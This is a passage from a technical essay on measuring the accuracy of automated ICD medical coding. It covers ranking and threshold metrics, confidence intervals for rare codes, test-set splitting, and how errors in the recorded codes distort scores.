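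*Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) argues that recall is more valuable than precision in practice, since finding a missing code can take a coder much longer than rejecting a wrong suggestion. It also points out that studies use different values of k, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, PLM-ICD's precision is 69.9% at k = 8 but 55.0% at k = 15.

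The number of codes recorded for a note limits both precision at 8 and recall at 8. A note with five codes cannot have a precision at 8 above 0.625, and a note with 16 cannot have a recall at 8 above 0.5. R-precision avoids this by setting k to the number of codes recorded for each note, and PLM-ICD scores 57.9% on it. Precision at k also barely measures accuracy on rare codes. If a note has 16 recorded codes, a program can score 100% on precision at 8 by predicting eight common codes from among them.

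### Why AUC-ROC flatters rare codes

AUC-ROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against the share of negative notes that a program wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning. Pick a random note with the code and a random note without it, and AUC-ROC is the probability that the note with the code has the higher score:

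AUC-ROC = (pairs in which the positive note scores higher) / (P × N),

where P and N are now the numbers of positive and negative notes, and a tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a rare code has five positives among 13,000 notes, and the program ranks them in places 96 to 100, below 95 notes that do not have the code. Each positive still outscores 12,900 of the 12,995 negatives, so AUC-ROC is 12,900 / 12,995 = 0.99. But a coder would have to read 100 notes to find all five positives. Precision at that threshold is 5% and F1 is 0.095, and no other threshold gives a higher value for either.

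For a common code, the same AUC-ROC means the classifier is very good. If 86 negatives rank above all 1,300 of the code's positives, AUC-ROC is again 0.99, but the top 1,386 notes include every positive, so precision is 94%. AUC-ROC measures errors as a share of the negatives, so the rare code's 95 errors barely lower it when there are almost 13,000 negatives, even though those errors outnumber the code's 5 positives 19 to 1.

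Average precision puts the errors in relation to the positives. Going down the ranking, researchers note the precision at the place of each positive and average the results:

Average precision = (1 / P) × Σ (precision at the rank of each positive).

For the five patients, this is (1/96 + 2/97 + 3/98 + 4/99 + 5/100) / 5 = 0.03. The result approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Like AUC-ROC, AUC-PR is undefined for a code with no positive cases in the test set.

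The choice of average also affects AUC-ROC. Macro AUC-ROC is the mean over codes. For micro AUC-ROC, researchers pool every combination of a note and a code, and the result can be high even for a program that does not read the notes. In the example with one common and nine rare codes, a program that gives every note a score of 0.9 for the common code and 0.1 for each rare code has a micro AUC-ROC of 0.94, because most recorded combinations involve the common code and most unrecorded ones involve rare codes. Its macro AUC-ROC is 0.5, the level of guessing.

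Even macro AUC-ROC can rank classifiers differently from macro-F1. In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Bi-GRU, an older recurrent network, has a higher macro AUC-ROC than the 2018 classifier of Mullenbach and colleagues (92.4 against 91.1) but a lower macro-F1 (10.6 against 16.0). On the full set of codes, Nguyen and colleagues report a macro AUC-ROC of 97.1 but a macro-F1 of only 5.4 for MSMN, a classifier that uses synonyms of the code descriptions.

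Gan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report AUC-PR as well as AUC-ROC. They cite PLM-ICD, whose macro AUC-ROC is above 95% on three MIMIC benchmarks while its mean average precision is below 70%. The arithmetic above supports their general point, but the two measures in this example may be averaged differently. Gan and colleagues describe mean average precision as an average over codes. Liu and Nguyen list the same mean average precision, 61.9, among the ranking measures, next to precision at 8 and R-precision, which suggests that it is an average over notes. It would then measure how high the recorded codes rank in each note's list of codes. Common codes would dominate it, and it would reveal little about whether the classifier can pick out the five patients with a rare disorder. A mean of 61.9 over thousands of mostly infrequent codes would also be surprisingly high next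 to a macro-F1 of 21.1, though a poorly chosen threshold could explain some of the gap.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that AUC-PR is not generally superior to AUC-ROC when positives are scarce, contrary to common belief. AUC-PR can unduly favor improvements for groups of patients in which positives are more frequent, so a higher AUC-PR does not prove that a classifier is better for everyone. AUC-ROC is still a poor guide to how many false alarms a coder will see. The right choice depends on whether the top of the ranking or the whole ranking matters for the task.

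### F1 by frequency band

Grouping codes by how often they occur in the training notes, and computing micro-F1 for each group, shows performance on rare codes more directly. Yock and colleagues use three groups and find that PLM-ICD scores 0.227 on codes with at most 100 training examples and 0.656 on codes with more than 1,000. A single micro-F1 for all codes would not show that gap.

To compute such scores, researchers have to assign each error to a band. A missed code belongs to the band of the code that coders recorded. A false positive has no recorded code, so Yock and colleagues put it in the band of the predicted code. If coders recorded a rare code for a fracture with delayed healing and the program predicts the common code for a new fracture instead, the rare band gets a false negative and the common band gets a false positive.

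The rule can change the result considerably. Suppose 50 notes contain 60 rare codes, and the program finds 20 of them and misses 40. It also makes 210 false predictions, 10 of rare codes and 200 of common ones. Under Yock and colleagues' rule, F1 for the rare band is 40 / (40 + 10 + 40) = 0.44. If researchers instead counted all 210 false predictions in the rare band, F1 would be 40 / (40 + 210 + 40) = 0.14. Yock and colleagues' rule is better for judging how a program handles rare codes, because the 200 false predictions of common codes are a different problem. But under this rule, a program can score well in the rare band and still code the notes with rare codes poorly overall.

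Within a band, the most frequent codes still affect the score most. A code with 100 training examples and a code with five both fall into the rare band, but the first will have about 20 times as many test positives, and so about 20 times the influence on the band's recall. A program could do well in this band and still miss nearly every code with fewer than ten examples. Nguyen and colleagues used five narrower bands, starting with codes that occur at most ten times, and computed both micro-F1 and macro-F1 within each. Narrower bands give more detail about accuracy on the rarest codes, but each contains fewer test positives, so the scores are less certain.

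### Credit for near misses

Hierarchical scores give partial credit for predictions that are close to the right code in the classification. The simplest version shortens the codes before comparing them. Gan and colleagues trained PLM-ICD on the 7,942-code benchmark. Its average Jaccard score was 42.1% for full codes, 45.0% for the first four characters and 51.2% for the first three. Ignoring everything after the third character adds only nine points, so wrong details within the right category explain just a small part of the classifier's errors. Most of its errors are categories it missed or categories it added that coders did not record.

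In *CoPHE*, Falis, Dong and colleagues (2021) developed a finer method that compares codes at several levels at once. Their example uses the ICD-9 category 364 (disorders of the iris and nearby parts of the eye). Coders recorded 364.11, 364.24 and 364.9, and a program predicted 364.11, 364.21, 364.3 and 364.41. Only 364.11 matches exactly. One level up, 364.21 and 364.24 both become 364.2, so the program gets credit there too. At the top level, all the codes become 364.

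An older method asks only whether each group is present, so at the top level it sees 364 on both sides and counts one true positive. Falis and colleagues count how many codes fall into each group. If the program predicted x codes in a group and coders recorded y, then

TP = min(x, y), FP = max(x − y, 0), FN = max(y − x, 0).

With four predictions and three recorded codes, this gives three true positives and one false positive at the top level, so the surplus prediction stays visible. Adding up the levels yields these scores:

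| Method | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact codes only | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.29 |
| All levels, each group present or absent | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.57 |
| All levels, counting codes in each group | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.63 |

Falis and colleagues applied the three methods to three classifiers on the 50 most frequent codes in MIMIC-III. The best classifier had a micro-F1 of 64.2 on exact codes, 68.5 with groups scored as present or absent, and 66.5 with groups scored by count. The extra credit did not change the order of the classifiers. Falis and colleagues advise reporting hierarchical scores alongside the ordinary ones.

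That advice is sensible because distance in the classification is a poor guide to how serious an error is. Suppose a program predicts S72.142A, a fracture of the left hip, for a patient who broke the right one. If researchers compare the codes at each length from three to seven characters, the two agree at three levels and differ at two, which gives an F1 of 0.6. Yet the error could cause trouble with a claim or a later operation. Closely related conditions can also be far apart in the classification. Cheng and colleagues give the example of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, and the malignant fluid that it causes around the lung. Coders have to report the two together, but the codes are in different chapters, so a program that confused one with the other would get no credit at any level.

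## How few test cases limit what can be known about a code

A program that finds three of the five test notes with a certain code has a recall of 60% for that code, as does a program that finds 300 of 500. The second figure is much more trustworthy because the test notes are only a sample of the notes the program might have to read, and with five of them, a single note moves the score by 20 points.

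### An interval for one code

Recall for one code is a proportion, p̂ = x / n, where n is the number of test notes with the code (its test positives) and x is how many of them the program found. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit this result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, contains every value p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

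Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If a program finds three of a code's five test cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of cases it finds is (0.984 ± 0.576) / 1.768, or 23% to 88%. The program might miss most cases of this code or find nearly all of them.

| Found | Measured recall | 95% Wilson interval |
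|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 43% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 300 of 500 | 60% | 56% to 64% |

The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable for rare codes. It gives an interval of 17% to 103% for three out of five, and one of zero width for none out of five.

Measuring a recall near 60% to within five points either way takes about 370 test stays with the code. If a sixth of all notes go into the test set, the code must appear in more than 2,000 stays overall. In MIMIC-IV, only 626 of the 26,096 codes appear in at least 500 stays. Precision is also hard to measure for a rare code, because its denominator is the number of times the program predicted the code, which is often zero, one or two.

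Five test positives are also too few to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that one program finds a code better than another. The most lopsided possible result is that one program finds all five and the other finds none. If the programs are equally good, each note that only one of them gets right is equally likely to favor either, so the probability of a result this lopsided in either direction is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%.

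These calculations assume the notes are independent. If the five notes come from two patients who were in hospital several times, their texts probably resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Codes that miss the test set

Many codes have no positive examples in the test set. If researchers randomly assign 10% of notes to the test set, a code with ten notes has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of having none there, a 39% chance of having exactly one, and only a 7% chance of having three or more. Researchers usually keep all of a patient's stays on the same side of the split, which makes a code more likely to be missing from the test set. If the ten notes come from four patients, the chance that the code is missing rises to about 66% (0.9⁴).

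Most rare codes appear in fewer than ten notes in the whole dataset. The 18,143 codes with fewer than ten occurrences have an average of 2.7 notes each, calculated from Liu and Nguyen's figures. The test set contains 16.2% of the notes, which works out to 0.4 positive test notes per code.

Stratified splitting reduces the number of absent codes by dividing each code's notes in the intended proportions. This is easy when every note has one label, but a hospital note has about 16 codes, and moving it to the test set moves all of them. Treating each combination of codes as a single label does not balance the counts of individual codes, a problem that *A Language-Agnostic Model for Semantic Source Code Labeling* (2019) describes for thousands of tags on programming questions. Its best test sets came from iterative stratification, which Sechidis and colleagues introduced in 2011.

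As Szymański and Kajdanowicz (2017) describe in *A Network Perspective on Stratification of Multi-Label Data*, that method first calculates how many notes with each code the training and test sets should receive. It then takes the code with the fewest unassigned notes and puts each of those notes into whichever set is furthest below its target for that code. It updates the counts for every code on those notes, then moves on to the code that now has the fewest unassigned notes. Rare codes come first because small classes are harder to divide evenly, as *Novel split quality measures for stratified multilabel Cross Validation* (2021) explains.

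With a 90/10 split, the stratification algorithm will usually put nine notes of a ten-note code in the training set and one in the test set. A code with four notes should have 3.6 in the training set and 0.4 in the test set. Once three notes are in the training set, it is short by 0.6 and the test set by 0.4, so the fourth note also goes to training. Codes with four notes or fewer will therefore mostly stay out of the test set, and half the codes in MIMIC-IV have at most three. Stratification works better for the 7,942-code benchmark, where every code has at least ten notes. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* used stratified sampling there after finding that poorly sampled splits had lowered earlier models' results.

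Stratification does not add cases, however. A code with one test positive has a recall of either 0% or 100%, and both results are compatible with a true recall of 50%. A larger test set would help but would leave fewer examples for training. In tenfold cross-validation, researchers train the classifier ten times and test it on a different tenth of the notes each time, so every note is tested once. A code with ten notes has ten test positives, but if the classifier finds six of them, the interval for its recall still runs from 31% to 83%. A code with three notes will be missing from at least seven of the ten test sets.

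### What pooling buys and costs

Combining rare codes into one band gives a much narrower interval. If 100 codes have five test positives each and the program finds 300 of the 500, recall for the band is 60%, with an interval of 56% to 64%. But the program may have found three notes for every code, or all five for 60 codes and none for the other 40. A hospital therefore learns almost nothing from the band's score about whether the program can recognize a particular disorder.

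Liu and Nguyen added older ICD-9 records to their classifier's training data, which raised its pooled F1 on the 18,143 rare codes from 8.4 to 10.7. They give no confidence interval, but the test set should contain nearly 8,000 positives for these codes, enough to measure the pooled score to within about a point. The improvement is therefore probably not due to which notes happened to be in the test set. But the test set averages only 0.4 positives per code, which is too few to tell which codes improved.

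Researchers can also pool codes by subject. *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* (2024) gives results by ICD chapter, which is more useful to someone who wants to know how well a program predicts codes for, say, circulatory disease. But a chapter mixes common and rare codes, so its micro-F1 would mostly reflect the common ones.

### Resampling notes or resampling codes

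F1 has no interval formula as simple as Wilson's, so researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw notes at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until they have a new set of the same size. They compute F1 on this set, repeat the procedure thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

Researchers can compute a confidence interval by resampling either notes or codes, and the two intervals support different claims. Suppose a test has 100 rare codes with five notes each, every note has only one rare code, and a program finds all five notes for 60 codes and none for the other 40. Resampling the 500 notes gives an interval of about 56% to 64%, which estimates how well the program would do on further notes from the same hospital with the same mix of codes. Resampling the 100 codes gives a wider interval, about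 50% to 70%, because success depends entirely on the code and the test in effect contains only 100 observations. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about rare codes in general, including similar codes that the test did not cover.

The Wilson interval is a better choice than the bootstrap for a single rare code. If a program finds none of five test positives, it also finds none in any resample, so the bootstrap interval for recall is 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 43%. A code with one test positive is also missing from about 37% of resamples, so computing macro-F1 again requires a rule for absent codes.

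In their 2026 evaluation, Yock and colleagues tested PLM-ICD on 150 notes, 50 chosen for each frequency band, and resampled the notes 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in its scores. Its micro-F1 was 0.227 on rare codes (interval 0.17 to 0.28) and 0.656 on common codes (0.63 to 0.68). The interval for rare codes is about twice as wide, mainly because the notes contain only 233 recorded instances of rare codes, compared with 1,403 of common ones. The gap between the bands is still far too large to be due to sampling chance. But those 233 instances can cover at most 233 of the thousands of rare diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV.

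Smaller differences are harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, two language models that search the coding manuals, score 0.354 (interval 0.30 to 0.41) and 0.329 (0.27 to 0.39) on the rare codes. Yock and colleagues acknowledge that such overlaps leave the ranking of closely ranked systems unresolved. But overlap is only a rough test, because both models read the same notes and a difficult note tends to lower both scores. Computing the difference between the models' scores in every resample removes much of this shared variation, and can reveal a clear difference even where the separate intervals overlap.

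In another experiment, Yock and colleagues removed an instruction about external-cause codes from the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6's F1 on rare codes went from 0.267 (interval 0.10 to 0.46) to 0.241 (0.08 to 0.44), which they describe as essentially unchanged. The experiment was too small to detect a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that the instruction has no effect.

Neither kind of resampling accounts for how much a classifier's scores change when researchers retrain it. Liu and Nguyen list a standard deviation of 2.3 points for PLM-ICD's macro-F1 of 21.1, but only 0.7 points for its micro-F1 of 58.5. A classifier trained only once can therefore come out a few points ahead on macro-F1 by luck.

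### One threshold or thousands

Small numbers also make it hard to choose a classifier's threshold. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when scores are calibrated, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that best F1. Calibrated means that, for example, 30% of notes with a score of 0.3 have the code.

The threshold that maximizes a code's F1 is half its best possible F1. This follows from the formula F1 = 2 × TP / (number of predictions + number of recorded codes), where TP is the number of correct predictions. One more prediction with a probability s of being right adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. A common code with a best possible F1 of 0.8 therefore needs a threshold of 0.4, while a rare code with a best possible F1 of 0.2 needs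 0.1. If both use 0.4, the classifier discards predictions of the rare code that would have improved its F1.

Researchers who tune one threshold on micro-F1 accept missing many cases with rare codes, because common codes supply most of the counts. Edin and colleagues chose their threshold this way in the Danish study, using a validation set of 5,000 patients. At the standard threshold, their model detected 21.3% of the 389 test cases with codes for suicide-related behavior. At 0.05, it detected 64.5%. But the validation set was probably too small to tune a separate threshold for these codes. If they are as frequent there as among the 270,000 test patients, the set has about seven cases.

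With two validation cases, the choice of threshold is close to arbitrary. Suppose the two notes with a code score 0.30 and 0.08, and three notes without it score 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. A threshold of 0.20 finds one case with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.67. A threshold just below 0.08 finds both cases but adds three false alarms, for an F1 of 0.57, so tuning would favor 0.20. If the first note had scored 0.09 instead of 0.30, the best threshold would have been just below 0.08. Slightly different wording in one discharge summary could therefore change the threshold used for this code in every future patient.

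In *ACE-ICD*, Le, Haddadan and Thieu (2025) measured the effect with a classifier for the 8,922 codes of MIMIC-III. Their 1,631 validation notes contained roughly three positive examples per code on average, and far fewer for most codes.

| | Validation micro-F1 | Test micro-F1 | Validation macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 62.9 | 62.7 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| A threshold for each code | 66.0 | 61.5 | 14.9 | 14.3 |

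Tuning a separate threshold for each code raised micro-F1 by 3.1 points on the validation notes but lowered it by 1.2 points on the test notes. Macro-F1 improved on both, but only a quarter as much on the test notes. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the threshold that scores best on a small sample often does so by luck. In *CODE-II* (2025), a study of heart diagnoses from electrocardiograms, thresholds tuned separately for each diagnosis gave three rare diagnoses an F1 of zero on the test set.

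Separate thresholds have some problems that more data would not solve. If a classifier has learned nothing about a code and gives every note the same score, predicting the code for every note maximizes its F1. Lipton and colleagues saw this when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. With thresholds chosen to maximize macro-F1, their system assigned the term "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles.

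Researchers can compromise between one threshold for all codes and a separate threshold for each. They can set one threshold per frequency band, so that hundreds of positives from rare codes are pooled to set a single threshold. They can also rely more on a code's own best threshold when the code has more validation positives. For example, they could weight that threshold by n / (n + 20), where n is the code's number of validation positives, and weight the band's threshold by the remainder. If the code's best threshold is 0.30 and the band's is 0.15, a code with two positives gets 0.16 and a code with 200 gets 0.29. Researchers would have to test the choice of 20.

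Another option is to set the threshold by how bad each kind of error is, which Gan and colleagues criticize global thresholds for ignoring. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the program should predict the code whenever its probability is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. This threshold doesn't have to be tuned for each code, but it requires calibrated scores, and PLM-ICD's scores are apparently not calibrated. If they were, then by Lipton and colleagues' rule, the threshold of 0.45 that Yock and colleagues found best for micro-F1 would imply a micro-F1 of 0.9, far above what the classifier achieves.

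### Ranking thousands of codes

Researchers often sort codes by F1 to see where a program does well or badly, which is reasonable if every code has many cases. Sved and Lu rank 50 codes, from Z95.1 (an earlier coronary bypass) with an F1 of 0.912 down to D72.829 (elevated white blood cell count) with 0.457. Each code has more than 9,000 admissions in the database, so a new test is unlikely to reverse the top and bottom of the list.

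A ranking of rare codes by recall can reflect nothing but chance. Suppose a program has a true recall of 60% for each of 1,000 codes, and each code has five positive notes in the test set. On average, the program will find all five notes for 78 codes (0.6⁵ = 7.8%) and none for ten codes (0.4⁵ = 1.0%). Someone who saw 100% recall for the first group and 0% for the second might look for a medical explanation, although both groups would average about 60% on a new test.

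Chance variation from small numbers of test cases may explain some of the scatter in the Danish results. Edin and colleagues find that some rare codes have high F1 scores and conclude that factors other than frequency affect accuracy. They are probably right, since they also find low scores for common codes that are mostly used as secondary diagnoses. But their test set is about 15% as large as their training set, so a code with 40 training cases would have about six test cases, and a few such codes will score well by luck. When they compared hospital departments, they left out those with fewer than 100 test cases. A similar minimum for codes would make a ranking more reliable but would exclude most of the tail.

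Significance tests for individual codes have the same problem. If two programs are equally good on 2,000 codes and researchers test each code at the 5% level, up to 100 codes will seem to show a difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025% per code. To reach that level, a code needs at least 17 notes that only one program gets right, and all 17 must favor the same program, so a code with five test positives could not pass.

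The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the codes it flags, so if researchers set the limit at 10% and it flags 40 codes, about four of them may be false. That error rate is acceptable for choosing codes to examine more closely, but the procedure still can't detect a difference in codes with almost no cases. Researchers studying a particular rare disorder do better to specify its code before the test and collect more notes for it, from other hospitals if necessary. Comparing patient groups requires even more notes, because each code's positive cases are then split among the groups.

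## Whether the recorded codes are correct

Every score in the previous sections is calculated as if the recorded codes were correct. If a coder overlooked a patient's gout, a correct prediction of gout counts as a false positive, and if a coder recorded gout by mistake, correctly leaving it out counts as a false negative. The scores measure agreement with the coders of one Boston hospital, which is the same as accuracy only where those coders were right.

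### Checks on the MIMIC codes

In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) looked for codes missing from MIMIC-III. About 92% of its discharge summaries have a section that lists the patient's diagnoses. Searle and colleagues used software to recognize medical terms in these sections and compared the results with the recorded codes. For each of the ten most frequent codes, between 0% and 35% of occurrences were possibly missing. The code for high blood pressure had 3,312 possible omissions, or 16%.

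These are only possible omissions. A student and a qualified coder checked up to ten per code, 1,580 in total, and judged 88% correct. Some listed diagnoses also have a more specific code that the original coder may have used instead, as Searle and colleagues acknowledge for septicemia. But the software read only one section of each summary, so it would have missed conditions mentioned only in other sections.

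The check covered only the 400 most frequent of the 6,841 codes, so we can't assume the 35% figure applies to rare codes. Omissions could be more common among rare codes, because a coder may not know that an unusual code exists. They could also be less common, because an unusual disease is often the reason a patient is in hospital and is hard to overlook, whereas many of the possible omissions Searle and colleagues found were chronic conditions that were probably not the reason for intensive care.

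There is little evidence on the accuracy of less common codes. *Accuracy of identifying incident stroke cases from linked health care data* compared British stroke codes with an expert review of the records. Codes for bleeding in or around the brain were less accurate than in two earlier British studies, but the number of patients was small, and such bleeding is uncommon rather than rare.

In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), medical professionals marked the text that supports each code in 150 MIMIC-IV summaries. They found support for 2,223 of the 2,422 recorded codes, so about 8% had none. Many of the sample's 1,044 different codes must be infrequent, but the 8% figure does not separate rare codes from common ones.

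*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger gap when professional coders re-coded 302 MIMIC-III inpatient stays from scratch. They confirmed only 2,370 of the 5,250 recorded codes (45%) and added 1,044 others. Missing documents explain part of this gap. More than a third of the stays had no operative notes, so coders could not assign some procedure codes. These make up a third of the unconfirmed codes, and excluding them raises the confirmed share to 55%. The coding guidelines had also changed since the original stays.

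The two results differ so much partly because the tasks differ. Someone looking for text to support a given code will often find some, even if they would not have chosen that code themselves. The share of MIMIC codes a careful coder would independently assign is therefore probably well below 92%, but the missing notes and changed rules make 45% too low.

### Why coders record different codes

*From Documents to Spans* points out that the public MIMIC-IV release leaves out parts of the patient's chart, and some recorded codes are based on those parts. In MDACE, 87% of the supporting passages for inpatient codes were in discharge summaries and 9% in physicians' notes. If 8% of codes have no support in the summary, a program that predicts only codes supported there has a recall of at most 92%. A trained classifier can do a little better by guessing likely codes, such as high blood pressure for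 an older patient with heart disease, but it can't do this for a code with only three cases.

Vague notes also lead to errors. Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, had experts re-code the principal diagnosis of 445 stays at a Malaysian hospital without seeing the original code. The hospital's coders had been right in 76% of cases overall, 81% when the discharge summary stated the main diagnosis in full, and about 40% when it left the diagnosis blank or used a vague term such as "unwell".

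Payment influences what coders record. The MDACE coders initially disagreed about symptoms and external causes because these codes are not essential for billing, so some coders record them and others don't. Many external-cause codes are rare, so whether some rare codes appear in the data may depend on who coded the stay. Payment can also encourage extra codes. Private Medicare plans receive more money for members with more diagnoses. The economists Geruso and Layton found that risk scores based on diagnoses were 6% to 16% higher in these plans than in traditional Medicare, a finding cited in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the extra diagnoses may be real conditions that coders had no reason to record under traditional Medicare.

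Coders under time pressure also miss diagnoses. Searle and colleagues found more possible omissions in hospital stays with longer lists of diagnoses (correlation 0.50), though a longer list also gives the software more terms to find.

Finally, one note can have several defensible sets of codes. Shing and colleagues compared the codes that two teams had assigned to the same 110 outpatient notes and found a Jaccard score of 73%. Clinical coders then audited every code and judged 90% of one team's codes and 86% of the other's to be defensible. Removing the codes they rejected raised the Jaccard score only to 77%. For one patient, the teams had no code in common. One team recorded "other constipation" and a missing COVID-19 vaccination, the other recorded "constipation, unspecified" and quadriplegia, and an auditor accepted all four codes. A program that reproduced one team's codes exactly would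 have an F1 of about 0.84 when scored against the other's.

Shing and colleagues call these consistent preferences "coding style". When they described a dataset's style to a language model, its F1 rose by up to 26 points on outpatient notes but fell slightly on MIMIC-IV, from 48.8 to 46.1. They developed the description on visits with about two codes each and suspect that it does not suit hospital stays with 14 or more. It is still unclear how much of the disagreement in MIMIC is style and how much is error.

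### Human coders and models compared

Gan and colleagues use a review of 32 British studies to compare PLM-ICD's accuracy with that of humans, and conclude that the classifier is at best half as good as an average human. The table also lists the other comparisons from this section and one more, in which hired coders worked on MIMIC-III notes.

| Codes compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British coders and auditors, 32 studies | "Accuracy", defined in various ways | Median 83.2% (50% to 98%) |
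| British coders and auditors, 50 episodes | All codes right | 54% |
| Malaysian coders and experts, 445 stays | Principal diagnosis right | 76% |
| Two teams, 110 outpatient notes | Jaccard | 73% |
| PLM-ICD and recorded codes, MIMIC-IV ICD-10 | Jaccard | 42% |
| Hired coders and recorded codes, 508 MIMIC-III notes | Jaccard | About 11% |

The 83.2% and 42% figures are only loosely comparable, partly because they use different measures. Some of the British studies required only the first three characters of a code to match, and most required four. The 42% is a Jaccard score, which is lower than the share of codes that are right. If both lists of codes are equally long, a score of 42% means that about 59% of the codes agree. This adjustment alone reduces the gap from 41 points to 24.

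The British coders and PLM-ICD were also tested under different conditions. Auditors judged the coders, while PLM-ICD was scored against billing codes that no one had audited. Its only input was the discharge summary, and MIMIC's patients are sicker and have more diagnoses than most patients. PLM-ICD almost never gets every code for a stay right, which is good evidence that it cannot replace coders, but the data do not show that it is half as good as they are.

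*Read, Attend, and Code* (Kim and Ganapathi, 2021) came closer to a fair test. It compared a classifier with two hired professional coders on the same MIMIC-III summaries, scoring both against the recorded codes. The classifier's Jaccard score was 42.0%, 3.9 times the coders' score. But the classifier had learned the habits of the hospital's own coders from about 48,000 notes. The hired coders had to pick from a list of 4,075 codes on a website, and they finished 508 notes in about 30 hours. Even if each of them worked all 30 hours, they spent about seven minutes per note, while a typical inpatient coder needs 24 minutes per chart.

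The hired coders' recall was 12%. Together with their Jaccard score, this implies that about half the codes they chose matched the record, but they chose only a quarter as many codes as the hospital did. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what to include. Kim and Ganapathi say that neither set of codes is the truth.

The MDACE coders had more time and could see the original codes, but their overlap with the record was only 2,370 of 6,294 codes, or 38%. Excluding the procedure codes they could not assign, the overlap was about 44%. PLM-ICD's average Jaccard score on MIMIC-III is also 44%. If careful professionals agree with the record no more than a classifier does, we cannot use agreement with the record to judge which of them codes better.

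### What a few wrong records do to a rare code

Suppose a code has T true cases in the test notes. Coders missed m of these and wrongly recorded the code for w other patients. A perfect program, which predicts the code for exactly the T true cases, would get these scores:

Recall = (T − m) / (T − m + w)

Precision = (T − m) / T

| True cases | Wrongly recorded | Missed by coders | Recall | Precision | F1 |
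|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 99.7% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 99.7% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

If coders wrongly add a code to three records, a perfect program's measured recall hardly changes when the code has 1,000 true cases, but it falls to 50% when the code has only three. Missed cases lower measured precision instead, because the program's correct predictions count as false alarms. If coders miss the only patient with a code, the code seems to be absent from the test set, and a correct prediction can only lower the program's score.

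The same number of errors is a plausible assumption for both codes because many wrong records of a rare code probably come from patients with a common one. Suppose 1,000 patients have a new hip fracture, and for three of them the coder enters the seventh character for delayed healing, which produces a code with three true cases. The common code loses 0.3% of its cases, while the number of records for the rare code doubles. In the 122,278 ICD-10 notes of MIMIC-IV, one such error in 40,000 notes would produce three wrong records. The reverse error can add at most three wrong records to the common code, since only three patients have delayed healing. If coders instead got 10% of the records for every code wrong, the limit on recall would average 90% for rare and common codes alike.

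Even if errors were proportional, they would not be spread evenly over rare codes. With 10% of records wrong, a code with three records has a 73% chance of having no error and a 24% chance of having exactly one, which would limit recall to 67%. If a program finds two of the three, someone has to read the third note to tell whether the program missed a patient or read all three notes correctly.

Pooling codes reduces sampling uncertainty but does not correct wrong records. If 1,000 codes each have three correct and three wrong records, a program that assigns every code correctly has a pooled recall of 50%, with an interval of about one percentage point either way. This estimate is precise, but it mostly reflects the coders' errors. Wrong records also affect training, since a classifier trained on a code's six notes learns from as many false examples as correct ones.

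### Re-coding, evidence and disputed predictions

Experts could code the notes again to correct any errors, but this is expensive. Searle and colleagues estimated that, at five minutes per note, two coders would need about 115 weeks and $316,000 to code all of MIMIC-III. At the 30 minutes that Motzfeldt and colleagues cite for an inpatient case, it would take six times as long.

Expert codes also contain errors. Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, released 207 outpatient notes that two experts had coded, with arbitration where they disagreed. Shing and colleagues audited two sets, one of them from this benchmark. The auditors rejected 23 of the 225 codes in the benchmark set and 31 of the 228 in the other, which had only one coder per note, so the second coder and arbitration made little measurable difference.

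Choosing the correct codes by majority vote may remove rare ones. In *RuCCoD* (2025), a set of Russian records, agreement between experts on the codes was 50%, and a code in the test set counted as correct if at least two of three experts chose it. If each expert independently has a 30% chance of recognizing a rare code, the chance that at least two recognize it is 22%.

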